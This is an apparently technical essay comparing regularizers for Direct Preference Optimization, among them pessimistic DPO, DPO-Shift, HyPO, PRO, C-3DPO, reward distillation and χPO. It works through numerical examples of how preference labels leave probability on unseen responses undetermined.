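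The labels contain no information about C, so each value of m reflects an assumption about unseen responses. On these policies, the forward KL equals −0.8 log m − 0.2 log(1 − m) plus a constant, and it is lowest at m = 0.8. In general, minimizing forward KL keeps every component at its reference mass.

Reverse KL gives component k a mass proportional to

(reference mass of k) × exp(−D_k),

where D_k is the reverse KL between the policy and the reference within the component. For {A, B}, the shares have moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, so D is 0.13 and the component loses a little mass to C. An unseen response has D = 0, so all unseen responses gain or lose probability by the same factor.

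The log-likelihood of chosen responses rises with log m, so maximizing it pushes m to 1. This amounts to assuming that C is worse than B, which lost most of its comparisons.

### Likelihood terms and pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives a likelihood term from pessimism about the reward. The resulting method is Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). The policy π should do well even against an adversary who chooses the reward r to minimize

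η { E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) } + L(r).

Here b is a baseline policy, E denotes an average over a policy's responses, L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss and η is a weight. The adversary's objective favours a reward that fits the labels but gives the policy little advantage over the baseline, so overrating a response that the policy favours does not improve that objective.

If the adversary moves first, the policy's best reply is the closed-form solution π_r, which achieves an average reward minus KL penalty of β log Z. The reward of every response is β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, so subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels β log Z. What remains, apart from a constant, is

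L_DPO(π_r) − ηβ Σ_y b(y) log π_r(y).

The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on samples from the baseline. (The derivation assumes that the order of the two players' moves doesn't matter.) As a tie-breaker, this loss gives each component the mass that the baseline gives it, so pessimism determines m only once the developer has chosen a baseline. If the baseline produces only chosen responses, m goes to 1. If the baseline is the reference policy, the loss is the forward KL up to a constant, and m is 0.8.

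Fisch and colleagues make the second choice in pessimistic DPO, which adds γ times the forward KL to the DPO loss. The KL term also gives one-sided labels a finite optimum. With a single label for A over B, β = 1 and γ = 0.01, the optimum is about (0.797, 0.003, 0.200).

Their Theorem 2 concerns the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the reference across a set of plausible reward models. According to the theorem, this is whichever of the models' RLHF policies has the smallest forward KL. The result requires the set to include all averages of its members. Suppose the set contains only two reward models, which both fit the A–B labels but give C rewards of 0 and 3. The best worst-case policy is then (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), which is optimal when C's reward is 0.69 and so for neither model. If the set instead contains every reward model that fits the labels, the theorem applies and also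 gives m = 0.8.

Computing the forward KL exactly would require a sum over all responses. Fisch and colleagues, in their analysis of the optimum, estimate the forward KL from the labelled responses alone, assuming these came from the reference policy. This estimate changes the tie-breaker for a tabular policy, because the baseline then contains only A and B and m goes to 1. Fresh samples from the reference would help in a three-response example, but with 10^94 possible answers, they would still miss almost every unseen response.

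Likelihood terms on labelled responses add almost no computation, since DPO already computes the probabilities, but they train the model to imitate the data. When labels favour one response three to one and β = 0.1, the optimal odds under DPO are 59,049, whereas the likelihood of the chosen responses is highest at odds of 3. A larger weight on the likelihood term therefore weakens the preference the model learns from the labels. It also doesn't guarantee good text. Cho and colleagues found that a model trained with such a term produced meaningless fractions.

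### Changes inside the sigmoid

Arka Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to stop the chosen response from losing probability. As Asadi and colleagues describe it, the method puts a penalty of

max( 0, −log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] )

inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference.

With three-to-one labels on A and B, this penalty pushes m to 1, but with a single label for A over B, a larger margin can offset it. At β = 1 and a penalty weight of 1, a policy with π(A) = 0.4 and A 100 times as likely as B has a loss of 0.01, and so does a policy with π(A) = 0.04 and A 1,000 times as likely as B. As B's probability goes to zero, the loss can approach zero for any positive m. If the penalty were outside the sigmoid, a larger margin could not offset it this way.

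*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1. Raising both log-ratios by c then increases the expression inside the sigmoid by (1 − f)βc, whereas in standard DPO it has no effect. If the labels favor one response three to one, any f below 1 pushes m, the total probability of the two compared responses, to 1. If every label favors the same response, m can again take any value as the loss approaches its minimum.

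A theorem in the DPO-Shift paper compares one training step under DPO-Shift with one under DPO. The chosen response ends up with a higher probability under DPO-Shift if its gradient points in a similar direction to the rejected response's. For Llama 3-8B on the UltraFeedback test set, this similarity was positive for 71.4% of pairs. By the same analysis, DPO-Shift would reduce the margin between the chosen and rejected responses for 81.7% of pairs. The paper therefore recommends keeping f close to 1.

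### Reverse KL on fresh samples

*The Importance of Online Data* introduces Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds λ times the reverse KL to the DPO loss. At each step, the current policy generates responses to prompts from the dataset. The algorithm needs no labels for these responses. It compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference, and lowers the probability of those that have become much more likely than they were under the reference.

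The choice between reverse and forward KL matters a lot for rare responses. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 10^(−30), and a policy gives it 50% and divides the rest among the other responses in the same proportions as the reference. The forward KL is only log 2, or 0.69, because every other response has lost half its probability. The reverse KL is about 34. The response would make up half of the policy's own samples but almost never appear in samples from the reference.

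The researchers tested HyPO on the TL;DR summarization data with Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also outperformed DPO when each method was used to train the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. In summarization, HyPO's win rates were still lower than PPO's.

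An exact reverse KL term determines the probability of every response in a tabular policy. But a tabular policy could fit the TL;DR labels with almost no divergence from the reference, because the labelled summaries are so improbable. The remaining 49 nats of divergence in the larger model therefore came mainly from shared parameters, which carried changes over to unseen summaries. HyPO limited those changes without specifying which summaries should become more probable.

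HyPO has to generate text during training. According to Guo and colleagues, sampling from a language model is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on existing text. HyPO still doesn't need a reward model or a value network (a second model that PPO uses to estimate future reward).

### Restoring the full regularizer

Guo and colleagues find a different remedy by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. Let p be the share of judges who prefer the first response in a pair and let d be β times its margin over the second. Then

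−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) = −(p − ½)d + KL(½ ‖ σ(d)) + log 2,

where the KL divergence compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(d). For three-to-one labels and d = ln 3, the three terms on the right are −0.275, 0.144 and 0.693, which add up to the familiar 0.562.

The first term rewards the preferred response and uses the labels. The second pulls the margin towards zero and does not involve p. Guo and colleagues average over all pairs from a response distribution μ, which gives their Theorem 3.1. The population DPO loss has the same gradient as

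−β Σ_y μ(y) s(y) log π(y) + ½ × (average of KL(½ ‖ σ(d)) over pairs from μ),

where the score s(y) is the average probability that y beats a response from μ, minus one half.

Ordinary DPO evaluates both terms on labelled pairs only. But the second needs no labels, so a developer can apply it to every possible pair and give it a weight α. Theorem 3.2 states the condition for the optimum, if one exists. With h(y) for the log-ratio of y, it is

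α × average over y′ of { σ( βh(y) − βh(y′) ) − ½ } = ŝ(y) × μ̂(y)/μ(y).

μ̂ is the distribution of labelled responses and ŝ is the score estimated from the labels. For an unseen response, μ̂(y) is zero and so is the right-hand side. The left-hand side increases with h(y), so it is zero at only one value of h(y), which all unseen responses must share. By Corollary 3.3, the probability of each unseen response is the same constant C times its reference probability. The ratio of probability to reference probability is higher than C for responses with positive scores and lower for those with negative scores.

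This result removes the freedom entirely, but computing the full average is impossible for a language model. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), the practical method, therefore pools all unlabelled responses into a single "hyper response". The probability of the hyper response is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so no sampling is needed.

For pairwise data, one version of PRO is equivalent to adding artificial labels that tie every labelled response with the hyper response (the pool of unlabelled responses). In the comparison graph, the hyper response is a point with an edge to every labelled response, so the graph is connected. Each tie also counts as a win in both directions, so a finite optimum exists even when the original labels are one-sided.

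In the A–B–C example, as the weight on the ties approaches zero, the policy approaches (0.62, 0.21, 0.18), the same policy that gradient descent on free logits reached from this reference. A larger weight also changes the odds of A over B. If the hyper response makes up half of the distribution from which PRO draws its pairs, these odds fall from 3 to about 1.7.

PRO fixes the total probability of the unseen responses but not how it is divided among them. Guo and colleagues consider this much less serious than the freedom in DPO, since most unseen responses start with extremely low probabilities and a moderate increase would hardly matter. But the PRO loss does not keep the increase moderate. When the labelled responses have probabilities of about 10^(−107), the hyper response, which combines all the unseen responses, has practically all the probability before and after training. A nonsensical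 answer could rise from 10^(−30) to 0.99 without changing the loss if other unseen responses fell by the same total amount. For long answers, PRO therefore mainly anchors the labelled responses to their reference probabilities, and the division of probability among unseen responses depends on the model's shared parameters.

The experiments support PRO as a training method. On Pythia-6.9B with the HH-RLHF data and β = 0.1, response length rose sharply and the win rate fell under DPO, while both stayed roughly constant under PRO. Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback scored 6.06 on MT-Bench and 29.0% on IFEval with pairwise PRO, compared with 5.52 and 19.2% with DPO. The two methods had almost the same raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

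With the same loss and the same hyper response, PRO can produce nonsense or a good model depending on the regularizer's weight, α. In a harder test, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in HH-RLHF and trained on individually labelled responses. With α at 2.5, PRO won only 5.57% of comparisons and produced repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β by a factor of ten or a hundred didn't solve the problem, but raising α to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% from the full dataset.

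### Constraints on the labelled pair

Asadi and colleagues add a second equation for the two probabilities in each pair. Their method, C-3DPO, asks that

φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x))

for an increasing function φ. They prove that if a policy satisfies this equation and has the optimal margin for a soft label, the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it. With φ(t) = t, the pair keeps its total probability. With φ(t) = log t, it keeps the product of its two probabilities, so the two log-ratios sum to zero.

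These conditions can conflict with the labels. If labels favour A over B three to one and β = 0.1, the odds of A over B must rise by a factor of 3^10. The logarithmic constraint would then multiply A's probability by 3^5 = 243, from 0.4 to 97, which is impossible. Long responses have probabilities low enough to allow such an increase, but chains of pairs cause another conflict. If labels favour A over B and B over C, the logarithmic constraints make the log-ratios of A and C equal, although the labels imply that A is better than C.

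In practice, C-3DPO only penalizes violations. The logarithmic version with a squared penalty adds

λ ( log-ratio of chosen + log-ratio of rejected )²,

and Asadi and colleagues set λ to 0.0002. If both log-ratios fall by 10, the penalty is 0.08. If both fall by 50, it is 2. The term therefore permits moderate displacement and mostly prevents collapse.

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and had Claude compare the outputs with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic versions did better than the versions that preserve the total. The logarithmic versions also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses towards ½ and −½.

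The added computation is negligible. For a prompt with N possible responses and one labelled pair, a policy that satisfies the constraint exactly still has N − 3 free dimensions, the same as under PRO with its pooled response. Neither method distinguishes good unseen responses from bad ones.

### Scores from a reward model

Reward distillation does make that distinction. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model r, then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences by minimizing the average of

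{ r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β × (margin of y₁ over y₂) }²

over unlabelled pairs. Their Theorem 1 states that the minimizer is the optimal RLHF policy for r, provided that the pairs cover all possible responses. The squared loss resembles IPO's, but each pair has its own target.

On a finite set of pairs, the components again determine what is free, but linking them no longer requires judges. A developer can sample a hundred responses to a prompt, score each once and connect them all with 99 pairs. Scoring is also faster than generating text and can be done before policy training starts. Fisch and colleagues also suggest reusing the labelled pairs for distillation, but this makes the margins finite while leaving the total probability of each component as free as before.

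When distillation adds pairs that include an unseen response C, the probability of C depends on the reward model's score for it, which the labels may not determine either. If that score is 5.26, distillation produces the policy that answers with C 96% of the time.

Fisch and colleagues tested this approach on TL;DR summaries, using preference data deliberately biased by length. A separate "oracle" reward model labeled the data and later evaluated the results. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, with the longer summary preferred in 20% to 80% of them. When the shorter summary was preferred in at least half of the pairs, all the methods with distillation outperformed DPO and IPO. The best method in that range used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases, and a forward KL term.

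Pessimistic DPO, which adds the forward KL term without a reward model, showed no advantage over the distillation methods, so the reward model scores seem to have contributed more than the KL term alone. On the Anthropic Helpfulness data, which had no artificial bias, the method with five reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

### A stronger divergence

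*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes the link between rewards and probabilities. Its method, χPO, adds a χ²-divergence to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The χ²-divergence depends on the squares of the probability ratios, so it penalizes large increases much more heavily. In the DPO loss, this changes a single line. As *SquareχPO* (2025) writes it, the implicit reward is no longer β log u but

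β φ(u), with φ(u) = u + log u and u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

When the ratio u is small, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO, but when u is large, the implicit reward grows in proportion to u.

Under χPO, shifting the log-ratios of A and B by the same amount changes the loss, but the loss still does not include C. Minimizing it at β = 1 requires φ(u_A) − φ(u_B) = ln 3, which is one equation in two unknowns. The policies (0.51, 0.29, 0.20) and (0.030, 0.010, 0.960) both satisfy it, and both have a loss of 0.562. Their odds of A over B differ (1.7 and 2.9), whereas DPO fixes these odds at 3. Each choice of component masses gives exactly one χPO minimizer, so K components leave K − 1 free dimensions, as in DPO.

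A limit on rewards constrains the policy more tightly under χPO than under the KL penalty alone. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to 485 million. Under χPO, φ(u) can differ by at most 20 between two responses, where u is the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability. These ratios average to one under the reference, so at least one response has u ≤ 1 and therefore φ(u) ≤ 1. No φ(u) can then exceed 21, which limits u to about 18. A group of unseen responses with a combined reference probability of one in a million therefore stays below 0.002%.

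χPO can have a performance guarantee under single-policy concentrability, which requires the reference policy to cover only the comparison policy. DPO's global coverage condition requires it to cover every policy. *The Importance of Online Data* conjectures that RLHF with a KL penalty has no meaningful guarantee under the weaker single-policy condition, because a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large probability ratios.

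The developer has to limit implicit rewards by restricting the set of allowed policies, because the χPO loss imposes no limit on responses outside the labelled pairs. The stronger divergence also restricts the probability of good responses. If the best answer has a reference probability of one in a million, a policy within the limit above can't give it a probability of more than 0.002%.

### Comparisons that connect components

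Additional labels can settle the probability of each component without any assumption about unseen responses, but only if they compare responses from different components. In the earlier example with four equally likely responses, judges prefer A to B and C to D three times in four. Four labels comparing B with C are enough to settle how the two pairs share the probability.

If three of those judges prefer C to B, the unique optimum gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. If three prefer B to C, the probabilities are 0.675, 0.225, 0.075 and 0.025.

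Developers often discard scores that could link more responses. For LLM-jp-4, another model scored four responses per prompt, but most of the pairs used only the best and the worst. Linking all four with three pairs would require no new scores and would determine three odds instead of one. Pairs chosen by score would still have one-sided labels, so the margins would need label smoothing or a similar remedy. No such scheme comes close to linking all possible responses.

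Sampling from the current policy helps decide which unseen responses to compare with labelled ones first. If a policy answers with C 96% of the time, almost every fresh sample is C, and comparing it with A soon shows whether that probability is too high. If C has a probability of 10^(−30), sampling won't produce it, but users won't see it either. Repeated sampling and labelling can therefore correct the policy when training has led to a bad one among those with equal loss. HyPO also samples from the current policy, which slows a shift of probability toward C, but it doesn't label the samples and so provides no evidence of whether C is good.

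Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, examined what kind of data improves DPO. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes that chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, and finds the optimum

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) [ π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ]^(1/β).

For a response that neither distribution produces, the ratio is 0/0, so the formula is undefined. The paper's Theorem 4.1 predicts that gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves the probabilities of such responses unchanged. With free logits, an unseen response's logit does stay the same, but its probability can still change, as C's did when it fell from 0.20 to 0.18. With shared parameters, even the logit can change.

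The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses that a reward model had ranked by quality. When the rejected response was always the worst one, replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, the quality of the rejected response mattered much less, with win rates between 33.6% and 36.5%.

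Pan and colleagues then mixed in rejected responses generated by the model itself.

| Chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Lower quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

A small share of on-policy data helped, mostly when the chosen responses were good, and doubling that share brought no further gain. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points in the higher-quality runs. These results fit the argument for sampling responses that the policy is likely to produce. However, the experiments didn't vary how the pairs connected, so the gain could also come from rejected responses that better match the model's own mistakes.

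### Can a remedy block useful generalization?

A developer usually wants some unseen responses to gain probability, since the best answer is rarely in the dataset. Asadi and colleagues, whose constraint is meant to keep probability from moving away from the pair, observe that the best models usually give more probability to some unseen answers. In the 16-feature simulation in *The Importance of Online Data*, DPO also correctly raised the probability of the best response, which appeared in no label.

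A remedy that stops chosen responses from becoming less probable can interfere with correct extrapolation. Suppose three responses have equal reference probabilities and lie at equal steps along one feature, such as clarity. Judges compare only the first two and prefer the second three times in four. If log-ratios are linear in the feature and β = 1, DPO gives the responses probabilities of 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69. If judges value clarity, this extrapolation is right, even though the probability of the second response has fallen from 0.33 to 0.23.

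Adding the negative log-likelihood of the second response to the loss with a weight of 1 changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.43, so the third response loses much of the probability the policy had correctly assigned to it. With a weight of 0.01, the third response keeps a probability of 0.68. In the A–B–C example, the same small weight would still push m to 1, because nothing in the labels or the tabular policy opposes it. In a short training run of a language model, however, a term with so little weight may barely move the policy before training stops.
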